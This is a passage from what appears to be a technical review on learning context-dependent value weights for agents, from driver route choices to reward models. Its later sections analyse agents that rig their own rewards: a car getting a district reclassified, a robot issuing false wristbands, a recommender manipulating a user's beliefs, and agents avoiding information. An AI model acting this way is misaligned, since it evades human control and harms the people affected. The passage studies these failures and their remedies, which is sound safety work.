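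On a real robot, the system succeeded in 85% of trials on average across eight tasks, compared with 67.5% for a policy trained on a single reward with fixed weights. It also handled a stack of three boxes after training only with two. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of switching, because the new system's first stage alone used twice as many simulated robots and graphics processors as the baseline. Its training episodes also continued after a box fell, whereas the baseline's ended.

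A designer could train a car's weight adjuster in the same way, but would first have to specify a single reward for the whole trip. If the driver really cares more about fuel inside the district, that reward has to weight a litre burned there more heavily than one burned on the bypass, so the designer still has to find the exchange rate that local weighting needs.

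## Learning the weights and the conditions from people

So far, a designer has supplied the weights, the contexts and the exchange rate between contexts. Few drivers could state these as numbers, but an agent can try to infer them from the routes drivers choose. In their paper on individual agents, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues split this problem into two tasks. The agent first learns the grounding, which measures how well a trip serves each value, and then the weights a particular person gives those values. A designer can also do the tasks separately, for example by getting the grounding from questionnaires and only the weights from behaviour.

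### Learning what each value measures

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, assuming the behaviour is optimal under that reward. It is poorly suited to learning a grounding because it mostly reveals which option is best. Suppose an expert in efficient driving always takes road A instead of B or C. Any scores that rank A highest fit this behaviour, so the order of B and C remains unknown. That order matters to an agent whose owner also cares about fuel, because the owner may be choosing between B and C.

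Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore learn the grounding from comparisons. An expert looks at two trips, $\tau$ and $\tau'$, and reports how much better one of them serves a single value. The report is a number $y$ between 0 and 1, which relates to the trips' scores $A(\tau)$ and $A(\tau')$ as follows:

$$y=\frac{e^{A(\tau)}}{e^{A(\tau)}+e^{A(\tau')}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model. Here $y$ measures the degree of preference for the first trip, though researchers usually read it as the probability that someone prefers that trip. Two equally good trips give 0.5. In the two-route example, the centre scores -1.8 on efficiency and the highway -2.1, so $y$ is 0.574. The natural logarithm of 0.574/0.426 is 0.3, which is the gap between the scores. Training adjusts a neural network's scores until they reproduce the experts' numbers as closely as possible.

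The size of the gap matters when the agent combines values. If an expert said only that the centre is more efficient, a gap of 0.5 would fit that statement as well as a gap of 0.3. With a weight of 2 on efficiency and 1 on sustainability, a gap of 0.5 would outweigh the highway's advantage of 0.8 on sustainability, and the agent would wrongly conclude that the driver prefers the centre.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that a network that fits the numbers perfectly recovers the true scores up to an added constant, which never affects a weighted ranking. The proof covers only trips that a chain of comparisons connects, so the network has to generalise to other trips. If the true scores are a weighted sum of $p$ measurable features, comparisons among $p+1$ well-chosen trips are enough in principle.

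No expert will report a preference of 0.574, so the researchers suggest asking for ratings and using them as the scores. A trip rated 5 against one rated 4 then gives a preference of 0.731. This treats every rating point as the same amount of alignment. If an expert's points are uniformly too large for one value, the weight fitted afterwards will be smaller, which limits the error. But if the step from 4 to 5 means more to the expert than the step from 1 to 2, no weight can correct the error.

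In Roadworld, the simulation of the Shanghai roads, the network learned from 7,000 comparisons among 2,500 trips and then ranked pairs of random trips correctly every time, for all ten sets of weights the researchers tried. This was an easy test because the network's three inputs, fuel, discomfort and time, were the three values themselves, so it only had to match each input to its value. In the firefighter simulation, where the scores follow rules that depend on the situation, training on 10,000 comparisons gave about 99% accuracy.

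### From behaviour to weights

For the second task, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use a form of inverse reinforcement learning called deep maximum entropy. The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights and computes how an agent with those weights would behave. It compares how often this agent and the observed one take each action in each state, adjusts the weights and repeats. Because the reward is a weighted sum, the adjustment to the weight on value $i$ comes down to

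$$w_i\leftarrow w_i+\eta\,\big(\text{observed total on } i-\text{current total on } i\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. If the observed driver is more comfortable on average than the simulated one, the weight on comfort goes up. When the totals match on every value, the weights stop changing, whether or not they are the driver's own.

For firefighters, the method recovered the weights almost exactly. For an agent with weights of 0.2 on professionalism and 0.8 on proximity, it estimated 0.201 and 0.800, even when it used the learned grounding, which had small errors. For drivers, the learned agents also reproduced the observed behaviour perfectly, apart from choices between equally good routes, but several sets of weights were wrong. The table shows three of the simulated drivers, with each triple giving the weights for sustainability, comfort and efficiency in that order. The last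 column gives the share of pairs of random trips that the learned weights ranked correctly.

| True weights | Average totals of the true driver | Learned weights | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | -6.80, -8.99, -4.82 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | -6.80, -8.99, -4.82 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | -6.77, -9.06, -4.81 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |

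The first driver gives sustainability no weight and the second gives it as much weight as any other value, yet their average totals are the same to two decimal places. Fuel use and travel time rise and fall together on these roads, so weight can move between sustainability and efficiency without changing the route.

How the simulated agents chose probably matters too. The drivers always took the best route. If a driver with fixed weights takes the highway in the two-route example, we can infer only that the weight on efficiency is at most 2.67 times the weight on sustainability. The firefighters chose partly at random, with better actions more likely. A driver who chose this way would take the centre on 45% of trips with weights of 2 and 1, and on 38% with weights of 1 and 1. The frequencies would therefore distinguish the two sets of weights, while a driver who always took the best route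 would take the highway with either. Inconsistent people may be easier to learn from, provided that they make most of their mistakes on close calls, as Boerstler and colleagues found in their kidney study.

An accuracy of 95% is good enough if the agent only has to predict choices on the same roads. The error becomes important when fuel use and travel time no longer rise and fall together. Suppose the city opens a road that scores 1 point higher on sustainability than the old one and 0.3 lower on efficiency, with equal comfort. The first driver in the table would reject it, because it lowers the driver's weighted total by 0.20. An agent with the learned weights would take it, because it calculates a rise of 0.01. Anyone who read the learned weights as a description of the driver would also wrongly conclude that the driver has some concern for the environment.

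Both simulations also favoured the method by letting the algorithm learn from the agents' complete policies, as if it had watched them for an unlimited time. A real system would have to estimate those policies from a limited number of trips. The group has tested a related method on real data, but only for single choices.

### Groups within a society

Learning separate weights for every person takes a lot of data, and many people have similar priorities. In their work on societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues sort people into groups, each with one set of weights, while all groups share one grounding. Each person compares pairs of trajectories and says which one serves each value better and which one they prefer overall, without having to say by how much.

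The algorithm alternates between assigning each person to the group whose weights best predict that person's answers and adjusting the grounding and the weights to fit the answers better. The goal is to find groups that differ clearly from one another and whose weights predict their members' answers well. At the same time, the algorithm trains a policy for each group and queries people about the trajectories these policies produce.

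Those extra questions were essential. The researchers compared their algorithm with an earlier version that learns only from a fixed set of comparisons, and with PbMORL, a method that learns a reward vector and a policy for every possible set of weights. The simulated societies had 15 firefighters with five value systems and 28 drivers with 14. The drivers valued reaching their destination, pedestrian safety and comfort. In the table, "loss" is the largest shortfall in utility from using the groups' policies instead of the best known ones, over the possible weights. Losses are comparable only within a column.

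| Method | Firefighters: answers predicted | Firefighters: loss | Drivers: answers predicted | Drivers: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of comparisons | 91.5% | 46.7 | 77.1% | 18.6 |
| PbMORL | 92.2% | 1.24 | 89.0% | 1.78 |
| New algorithm | 96.8% | 0.17 | 90.8% | 1.52 |

With a fixed set of comparisons, the model predicted 91.5% of the firefighters' answers but produced useless policies. Training a policy on a learned reward favours whatever behaviour scores highest, including behaviour unlike anything in the comparisons, where the reward may be badly wrong. Asking people about the policy's own trajectories exposes such errors. In Roadworld, the weights learned for the drivers were wrong but still produced the right routes. A designer therefore has to test separately whether a model predicts comparisons, recovers the weights and produces good behaviour.

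The new algorithm has a clear advantage for firefighters, but for drivers its loss differs from PbMORL's by less than the variation between training runs. It also requires less of people, who answer questions only about their own preferences and what each value means. PbMORL may require comparisons under any set of weights, and few people could say which trip they would prefer if they cared twice as much about safety.

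The algorithm did not recover the groups exactly. It found four or five groups of firefighters, close to the true five, but only four to six groups of drivers. Merging drivers with similar priorities may be sensible, since the algorithm is meant to give a concise description. The model predicted 91% of the drivers' overall preferences, but its learned grounding for comfort matched only 75% of their judgements about comfort. This is a more serious problem, because a weight on "comfort" in that model is partly a weight on something else. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also report that the algorithm sometimes learned two groups with different preferences but identical policies.

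### Weights that depend on the context

In a short 2025 paper on context, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues extend the same two tasks and propose a model with two parts. The first part, which all members of the society share, scores an option on each value based on features such as a route's length and average speed. The second part is specific to each person. It takes the features of the context and returns the weights that person uses to add up the scores.

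The model needs two kinds of data. Experts compare options on each value, as before, and each person compares options overall in a stated context. The learning problem nests one optimisation inside another:

$$W^*=\arg\min_W\;L_{\text{choices}}(W,G^*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad G^*\in\arg\min_G\;L_{\text{experts}}(G)$$

$L_{\text{experts}}$ measures how badly a grounding $G$ fits the experts' comparisons, and $L_{\text{choices}}$ measures how badly the weights $W$ fit people's choices, given that grounding. The grounding must fit the experts' comparisons as well as possible before the weights are adjusted to fit the choices.

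The order matters when, for example, many drivers avoid a tunnel because it frightens them. A model that fitted everything at once could account for this by giving the tunnel a low ecology score, although the tunnel causes no extra pollution. It would predict the drivers' choices better, but its ecology score would then partly reflect fear of tunnels. In the nested version, the experts' comparisons fix the tunnel's ecology score, so the drivers' avoidance shows up as an error that someone can investigate.

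A nested problem is hard to solve exactly, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest minimising one combined loss, $L_{\text{choices}}+\lambda L_{\text{experts}}$, with $\lambda$ large enough to give the experts priority. The strength of the protection then depends on $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is too small and enough people avoid the tunnel, the fear affects the ecology score again.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues would restrict the part that produces the weights to a few clusters of contexts or to explicit rules, because they doubt that any person has infinitely many value systems. Clustering also helps with learning, because all the choices in a cluster contribute to one estimate of the weights. The algorithm for societies assigns people to groups by how well each group's weights predict their choices, and it might be able to group contexts in the same way. Rules are more restrictive but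 easier to apply to a new context, because a driver can read "if the trip is for business" and know whether the rule covers tomorrow's journey.

The paper reports no experiment, and both of the group's 2026 papers on learning still list context-dependent value systems as future work.

Related methods do learn from real data, but their rewards have less structure. *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling with context-dependent rewards* (Zhao and Liang, 2023) trains a neural network on the routes of Shanghai taxis. The network takes features of the road and of the trip as a whole and returns a single reward. The reward can change with the context in almost any way, but it doesn't separate into values and weights. If the model avoids a road on some trips, a designer can't tell directly whether time counts for more on those trips or fuel for less.

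Developers often train language models with a reward model, which scores possible responses to a prompt. ArmoRM, a reward model that Wang, Xiong and colleagues presented in 2024, keeps the scores separate from the weights. It scores each response on attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and safety, and a second, smaller network reads only the prompt and produces the weights for combining those scores. The researchers first trained the attribute scores on ratings, then froze them and trained the weights on people's choices between responses. This is close to the two-part model for drivers, with the prompt as the context.

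ArmoRM's weights are positive and sum to 1. This constraint is harmless here because all the responses to a prompt share a context. But the weights can vary continuously from one prompt to the next, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn against. Nobody can inspect the weights for every possible prompt, and rewording a question could change them. The attributes are also correlated, since a correct answer is usually helpful too. So the weights that best predict people's choices may not show which attribute people care about, as with fuel and time on the Shanghai roads.

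### Inferring where each context applies

In another version of the problem, the designer knows the contexts and the priorities in each but not which context applies in each state. Rustagi and colleagues, whose planner merges and repairs separate policies for each context, let the agent infer this from an expert's behaviour. Their algorithm first computes the best policy for each context as if that context applied everywhere. Then, for each state the expert visited, it treats a context as a candidate if that context's policy matches the expert's action.

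The algorithm combines the evidence by Bayes' rule. For a state $s$, an observed reward vector $\mathbf{r}$ and a set of demonstrations $D$, the probability of context $c$ is

$$\Pr(c\mid s,\mathbf{r},D)\;\propto\;\sum_a \Pr(\mathbf{r}\mid s,a,c)\,\Pr(a\mid s,c,D)\,\Pr(c\mid D)$$

The first factor is 1 if the rewards fit the context and 0 if they don't. The second is 1 if the expert took action $a$ and the context is a candidate, and 0 otherwise. The last is the prior probability, which depends on how often the context appears among the candidates. If several contexts are equally probable, the algorithm picks the one the designer ranked highest.

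If no expert visited a state, there is no expert action to compare. Unless the rewards reveal the context, all contexts are then equally probable, and the state gets the one the designer ranked highest. With few demonstrations, much of the map may end up in that context.

Rustagi and colleagues gave the algorithm ten trajectories per problem from a simulated expert who knew the true contexts. The next table compares the resulting policies with those for known contexts.

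| Domain | Goal reached, contexts known | Goal reached, contexts inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Underwater robot | 100% | 97.2% |
| Warehouse | 100% | 96.4% |
| Taxi | 100% | 62.8% |

The taxi result also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 36 percentage points. The taxi reached its goal in 95.2% of runs with known contexts and unrepaired conflicts between policies, so wrong contexts did far more damage in this domain than the loops that the repair removes. The check for conflicts found none in any of the inferred cases because it requires only some chance of reaching the goal.

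Rustagi and colleagues expect more demonstrations to improve the results, which seems likely for states the expert rarely visited. But more data would not correct the errors that arise when an expert plans ahead and acts against the current context's priorities to avoid trouble later. At junction J, for example, an expert following a repaired plan might take the bypass because entering the district would only lead to turning back at the gate. Taking the bypass matches the fuel-first policy for the district, whereas the time-first policy for open country is to enter at J. The algorithm would therefore wrongly assign J to the district, and every further demonstration of the same plan would count as more evidence for that assignment.

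This inference is also easier than a real agent's would be, because the algorithm already has the contexts, the order of priorities in each and all the reward functions. A household robot would usually have to learn these from the same behaviour as well.

### Several explanations for the same choices

Suppose a driver faces the same two routes every day. She goes through the centre on weekdays and takes the highway at weekends. If she strictly prefers the route she takes each time, no fixed weights on efficiency and sustainability can explain her choices, but at least three other models can.

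- **Her weights switch.** She gives efficiency and sustainability weights of 3 and 1 on weekdays and 2 and 1 at weekends. The centre wins by 0.1 on weekdays, and the highway wins by 0.2 at weekends.
- **Her utility function is non-linear.** Each further hour at the wheel is worse than the last. Her utility is $-T^2-2F$, where $T$ is the day's total driving time and $F$ is the fuel used. At weekends she sets out fresh, and the highway wins by -6.81 to -7.24. On weekdays she has already driven for an hour, and the centre wins by -11.84 to -12.01, leaving out the fuel used earlier.
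- **The model omits a value.** Her weights are always 2 and 1, but on weekdays she takes her child to a school in the centre. The highway leads by only 0.2, so the centre wins if the school run is worth more than that to her.

Each model fits every choice she has made, so collecting more ordinary weekdays and weekends can't separate them. The useful data come from days on which the conditions come apart:

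| Situation | Switching weights | Non-linear utility | Omitted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday, school open, no earlier driving | Centre | Highway | Centre |
| Weekday, school closed, an hour of earlier driving | Centre | Centre | Highway |
| Weekend, an hour of earlier driving | Highway | Centre | Highway |

The first two situations are enough to tell these three models apart. If they never occur naturally, the designer can ask the driver what she would do in them. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues recommend research on active learning, in which the algorithm chooses its own questions, because a fixed dataset may not cover a complex environment or keep up with changing values. The algorithm could also choose questions that separate rival models. Guzmán and colleagues used a similar approach in their war dilemma, changing only whether people were willing and keeping the numbers of deaths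 the same.

The models are harder to tell apart when the proposed context is the accrued total itself, such as "after an hour of driving". A switch of weights and a non-linear function can then predict the same choices in most cases, but they differ in how the driver's exchange rate between time and fuel changes. Under the utility function above, an extra hour is about as bad for her as using $T$ more units of fuel, so the rate rises steadily from 2 units after two hours to 3 after three. Under a switch, the rate jumps once and then stays constant. To tell which model fits, the designer has to measure her exchange rate at several points in the day, which takes many more questions than finding out which of two routes she prefers.

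The third explanation, an omitted value, resembles a problem in medicine, where a dataset may lack a fact the doctor knew. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) describe doctors who give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the dataset doesn't record blood pressure, inverse reinforcement learning may conclude that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the doctors' decisions are mistakes. But it is just as possible that every decision was right. The choice between these readings depends on whether the analyst trusts the dataset or the doctors more.

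Benac and colleagues trust the doctors and ask how much information would have to be missing for their decisions to look nearly optimal. Their algorithm first learns one reward function for all patients in the usual way. It then keeps that function fixed and adjusts the reward for each patient's record, using the smallest total adjustment that explains the decisions the shared function doesn't. If small adjustments are enough, the recorded data probably cover most of what mattered. Large adjustments are a reason to collect better data or treat later analyses with caution.

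The size of the adjustment has to be limited because a sufficiently flexible adjustment can explain anything. At the extreme, it could encode the doctor's entire sequence of actions, which would make the fit perfect but worthless. A contextual value system with a separate context for every decision has the same problem.

Benac and colleagues ran tests that included simulated navigation and cancer treatment, as well as records from intensive care. They report that the adjustments grew with the amount of missing information and separated records by the hidden condition behind the decisions, but they stress that the method can't recover the missing information itself. For the driver, the method would probably add a bonus for the centre on weekdays, which would look the same whether it reflected a change in her weights, an hour of earlier driving or a child in the back seat.

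Other methods fit several reward functions instead of adjusting one. Benac and colleagues describe some that infer several hidden modes or decision-makers from a set of behaviour, and others that allow a person's goals to shift over time. Such a method could find that the driver has two modes without being told about weekdays. But a hidden mode only labels a group of past choices. To know which mode will apply tomorrow, the agent still has to connect the modes to a condition it can observe, and weekdays, earlier driving and school days would all fit her record equally well.

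An agent that has predicted every past trip can still choose the wrong route on a new one if it learned the wrong condition. On a public holiday that falls on a Tuesday, an agent that learned "weekday" would drive her through the congested centre for no reason. If she changed to a job with no commute, an agent that learned "after an hour of driving" would take the highway and miss the school.

Even if her weights do switch, local weighting still needs the exchange rate between contexts. In the two-part model of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, every comparison is within a single context, so no amount of such data would reveal that rate. The dataset would also have to include choices between contexts, such as the one at J between the district and the bypass.

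## When the agent misreads the condition or can change it

Unlike a car with fixed weights, a car with contextual weights needs to know whether a district is dense. It may misjudge this condition, and it may also be able to change it. Both problems arise at junction J, where the car chooses between the district and the bypass. If the weights inside the district are 10% larger than the pair that sums to 1, the bypass is the better route, with a score of -1.38 against the district's -1.50.

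### Acting on an uncertain context

If the district isn't dense, the outside weights apply there too, and the route through it scores -0.94. If it is dense, the route scores -1.496. A car that gives density a probability of $p$ therefore expects a score of

$$-0.94-0.556\,p$$

The bypass scores -1.38 in either case, so it is the better choice only if $p$ is above about 0.79. A car that is 75% sure the district is dense will still drive through it, because an unnecessary detour lowers the score by 0.44, while driving through a dense district lowers it by only 0.116.

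These totals depend on the exchange rate between contexts. If time matters equally everywhere, the inside weights are 0.8 and 3.2, and the car takes the bypass once $p$ exceeds about 0.10. The scale of the weights now matters even when both routes lie inside the district, because the car has to average totals from both sets of weights.

A simpler rule is to act on the most probable context, as Rustagi and colleagues' algorithm does when it infers contexts from demonstrations. At $p=0.6$, a car following this rule would treat the district as dense and take the bypass, worth -1.38, although driving through has an expected value of -1.27. Rustagi and colleagues have little alternative, because averaging over contexts requires an exchange rate between objectives, which strict orderings don't provide.

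The car could also check the condition before it decides. At $p=0.5$, it would drive through without checking, with an expected value of -1.218. If it could learn the condition first, it would take the better route each time and average -1.16, so the check is worth up to 0.058. A check is worth most, about 0.092, when $p$ is at the 0.79 threshold. But its result may soon be out of date. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* notes that the context can change between decisions, and counts such frequent, unpredictable changes among the hardest parts of reliable alignment.

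In experiments by Rustagi and colleagues, misreading contexts often kept a simulated taxi from reaching its goal, but a real TurtleBot did about as well when it inferred the contexts as when it knew them. The robot scored 0.88 on avoiding slippery tiles and 0.99 on avoiding narrow corridors when it inferred the contexts, and 0.90 and 0.93 when it knew them, over only five trials. The algorithm commits to one context per state, so these results don't show whether averaging over contexts would have helped.

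### Sharp boundaries

Suppose a district counts as dense if it has at least 5,000 residents per square kilometre. As the density rises from 4,990 to 5,010, the score of the route through the district falls by 0.556 and the car's choice reverses. A small counting error near the boundary can therefore lower the car's score by 0.44.

A designer could instead let the weights move steadily from the outside pair to the inside pair as density rises from 4,000 to 6,000. The car must still take one route or the other, so its choice reverses at about 5,580. But both routes have the same score at that point, and an error of 20 residents changes the district's score by less than 0.006, so a mistake there makes almost no difference.

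Whether gradual weights also fit the driver's values depends on the boundary's purpose. The legal age for buying alcohol is deliberately sharp, and a seller who treated a customer aged seventeen and a half as partly an adult would misunderstand the rule. The 5,000-resident threshold is probably a convenient cut-off for a harm that rises steadily, so gradual weights describe that harm better.

A sharp rule is useful because people can read it, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest rules as one way to make the link between contexts and weights interpretable. A driver can object to "favour fuel above 5,000 residents" more easily than to a curve. A few bands might be a good compromise between a sharp rule and a curve. If the weights change in three equal steps, the route through the district scores -0.94, -1.13, -1.31 or -1.50, depending on the band, and the car takes the bypass only in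 the top band. Misreading the density by one band then lowers the score by at most 0.116, and the rule still fits in a short table.

### When the agent can change the condition

Now suppose the car can submit corrections to the map that determines its weights. Getting the district reclassified would raise its best available score from -1.38 to -0.94, so it would accept a loss of up to 0.44 to do this. That loss is equivalent to 0.55 units of time outside the district, over a third of the time the bypass takes. The residents would be worse off because the car would then drive past their homes. A car with fixed weights would gain nothing from changing the map.

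Foresight doesn't prevent this strategy. If the car's model of the world includes how corrections change the map, a good planner will find the strategy just as it finds a shortcut.

Taking the bypass also changes which weights apply to the trip, but that is fine because the inside weights are meant to keep fuel from being burned in the district, and a car on the bypass burns none there. Reclassification, by contrast, changes only how much the fuel counts, since the car still burns it in the same place, around the same residents.

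Moving a harm to a place where it counts for less is harder to judge. Suppose a van has to run its engine while it waits and will burn 1 unit of fuel. This counts as a harm of 0.88 inside the district and 0.2 outside, so the van waits outside. Waiting in open country is the right choice. But if the van stops one street beyond the boundary, where there are 4,990 people per square kilometre, it lowers the counted harm by 0.68 and does the public almost no good. If the weights changed gradually, most of that reduction would disappear.

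An agent can also change the condition, and sometimes it should. If the weights depend on whether the driver is tired, the car could suggest a rest, or it could keep telling her that she seems wide awake. A contextual value system can't distinguish between these two actions, because it ranks the options within each context but doesn't rank the contexts.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) works through a case in which a robot manipulates the condition. The robot hands out "18 and over" wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks. Half the customers are adults, and the robot can judge this correctly from their looks two times in three. It loses 1 point for asking for identification, and 1 point if a human, who checks 1% of customers, finds a mistake. At the bar, it gains 1 point for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving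 someone without.

Each set of rewards works well on its own. A robot that only hands out wristbands gives them to people who look like adults, and one that only serves drinks respects the wristbands. When both sets apply, the honest policy earns an average of 0.497 per customer, while giving everyone a wristband earns 0.99.

The same can happen when the context is a person's state of mind. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a recommender system that can show conspiracy theories to a user, Bob. He would rate the first one at -100, but it would make him a believer, and he would rate each later one at +100. If the system scores each step by Bob's opinion at that step, which is local weighting with his opinions as the context, it scores highest by converting him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. Planning over a shorter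 period doesn't reliably prevent manipulation, because clickbait raises the score immediately and reduces the user's trust only later.

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on engagement come close to this objective. They support this with proofs and small worked examples, not trained systems. They describe real clickbait and chatbot flattery as consistent with their argument.

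### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while acting on it, and defines what it means for such an agent to steer its own learning. A car that has to find out whether a district is dense is one of these agents, since the answer determines which weights apply.

Let $h$ be a complete history of actions and observations. A learning process assigns each reward function $R$ a probability $P(R\mid h)$. The process is uninfluenceable if some rule $\eta$ fixes the probabilities of the reward functions from the environment $\mu$ alone, so that the history matters only as evidence about the environment:

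$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

Unriggability is a weaker condition. Let $e(h)=\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R$ be the average reward function after history $h$. The process is unriggable if, from any partial history $h_m$ onwards, the expected value

$$\sum_h P(h\mid h_m,\pi)\,e(h)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. Otherwise it is riggable.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. If the parents are certain to agree, asking either one reveals a fact, so the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. The child can still influence it, because the choice of parent decides the career whenever the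 parents would give different answers. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable.

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The process is unriggable because the chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half with or without the swap. But the agent will swap, since losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

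Riggable processes have a worse fault, which Armstrong and colleagues call sacrificing reward with certainty. The agent does something that is worse than an available alternative under every reward function it might learn. The car does this if it gives up 0.1 of reward to have the district reclassified and then drives through. This scores -1.04 under the outside weights and -1.596 under the inside weights, whereas driving through without seeking reclassification would score -0.94 and -1.496. The car loses 0.1 whichever weights are right, and it does so only to change which ones apply. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does this.

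They also used Q-learning to train agents in a twelve-square grid, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. The money is worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step lowers the score by 0.1. The standard agent learns its career from whichever parent it asks first, and until then it gives each career a probability of one half. The counterfactual agent uses the answer the mother would give, whether or not it asks her. In the table, "true score" means the score for the career the mother would name.

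| Parents' answers | Standard agent, by its own reckoning | Standard agent, true score | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | -0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each parent equally likely to give either | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

When the parents disagree, the standard agent walks to the mother for an answer it could already predict. When both would say "doctor", it avoids them and takes the money, because asking would end its uncertainty and leave it with the less profitable career. When the answers are random, it asks the father because he is closer. The low score in the last case depends on the researchers' decision to treat the mother as the authority, but the other two failures don't.

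The agents discovered these strategies by trial and error, although the problem was tiny. A car could learn to avoid information in the same way. Suppose its weights stay halfway between the two pairs until somebody officially surveys the district. The car scores -1.218 by driving through unsurveyed, but at best -1.38 if a survey finds the district dense. It would therefore avoid the survey even if it were already sure the district was dense. If its weights depended on its actual beliefs instead, a car that was sure would already apply the inside weights.

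### Conditions the agent cannot affect

The simplest remedy is to tie the weights to something the agent cannot influence. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent told to maximise the reward function someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago cannot change that function, but an agent told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write the note itself. For the car, the designer could tie the weights to the district's classification at the last census.

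Tying the car to the census may leave it with an outdated classification. This remedy also excludes conditions that the agent affects but that ought to matter, such as the driver's tiredness. The greatest loss is human control. If the city reclassified the district during a smog alert, the car would ignore the change. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want an unriggable one have to settle a great deal in advance.

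### The context that would have held without the agent

A designer can also use the note that the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own note, but that note isn't evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained. More generally, the designer picks a default policy and uses the reward function the agent would have learned by following it. The counterfactual agent in the grid works this way, and its default is to walk to the mother. For the car, the default could be to drive without submitting corrections. Submitting a correction would then not change its weights.

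Armstrong and O'Rourke apply this to the concert and make checking everyone's identification the default. They prove that the robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. But the actual wristbands no longer determine its reward, so the managers can't use them to control whom it serves.

Another of their methods avoids hypothetical wristbands by rewarding or penalising a drink only if a human checked the customer's identification. The robot can't influence the customer's age or who gets checked, so it has no reason to hand out false wristbands. A city could similarly score cars only on randomly chosen trips for which an inspector measures the density. Learning would probably be slow, since 99% of drinks would bring no reward or penalty. The proofs don't address learning speed, because they assume an agent that already knows how its environment works.

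It can also be hard to say what would have happened without the agent. If a navigation service routes thousands of cars away from a district, the streets there may be quiet only because of the service. Carroll and colleagues accept that this baseline can be difficult to define and recommend extra caution in such cases.

When the context is a person's state of mind, judging an agent by the preferences the person would have had without it gives it no credit for improving them, and can leave the person miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. Without the agent, he would never try to become one and would keep wanting to. An agent that judges by this lasting wish pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. Banning any influence over preferences would prevent this, but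 in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples the ban leaves the agent with nothing to do.

### Compensation for a switch

Armstrong and O'Rourke's third approach lets the condition change but cancels what the agent gains or loses by it. When the reward function switches from $R$ to $R'$, the agent receives a one-off payment of

$$C=V^*(R)-V(R')$$

where $V^*(R)$ is the best score it could have expected under the old function and $V(R')$ is what it now expects under the new one. If the car gets the dense district reclassified, the payment is -1.38 - (-0.94) = -0.44, which wipes out the gain. If the city decides that another, identical district has become dense, the payment is +0.44, so the car has no reason to resist.

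The drawback is that the agent doesn't prepare for the switch. A car that knows the district will become dense at six o'clock has no reason to be out by then. The compensatory reward must also apply only when the district's classification changes. If the car also received this reward for crossing the boundary, it could get caught in the loop between J and the gate again.

The amount of compensation has to be accurate too. If the designer estimates the gain from reclassification at 0.40 instead of 0.44, the car can still gain 0.04 from it. Armstrong and O'Rourke also point out that an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting the compensation, so it has no reason to preserve it. They suggest making the compensation slightly incomplete, which should make it more stable. They prove that the basic method works for an ideal agent that maximises its expected reward, but they did not train any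 agents with it.

### Choosing which perspectives count

An agent that can choose which considerations apply may get the outcome it wants without changing any facts or priorities. *Choosing the Lens* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) studies this in argumentation theory. In its example, a team proposes a change to a software service and has some say over whether performance, reliability or finance reviewers assess it. The team can change which reviewers' perspectives are active, but not how those perspectives rank.

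In their model, each argument belongs to a perspective. An attack succeeds if the attacker's perspective is active and ranks at least as high as the target's. If an attack fails, the model reverses it, so the argument under attack defeats its attacker. A worked example has four arguments:

| Argument | Perspective | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| t, the proposal | Performance | Nothing |
| a | Performance | t and b |
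| b | Reliability | t and a |
| d | Finance | b |

When all three perspectives are active, argument t fails under every ranking. Argument a has the same rank as t, so it defeats t unless something defeats a. Only b can defeat a, and if b ranks high enough to do that, it also defeats t.

The team can escape by switching off performance, its own perspective. The attack from a on t then fails because that perspective is inactive, even though nothing has answered the objection. If finance ranks above reliability and reliability above performance, d defeats b and nothing is left to defeat t.

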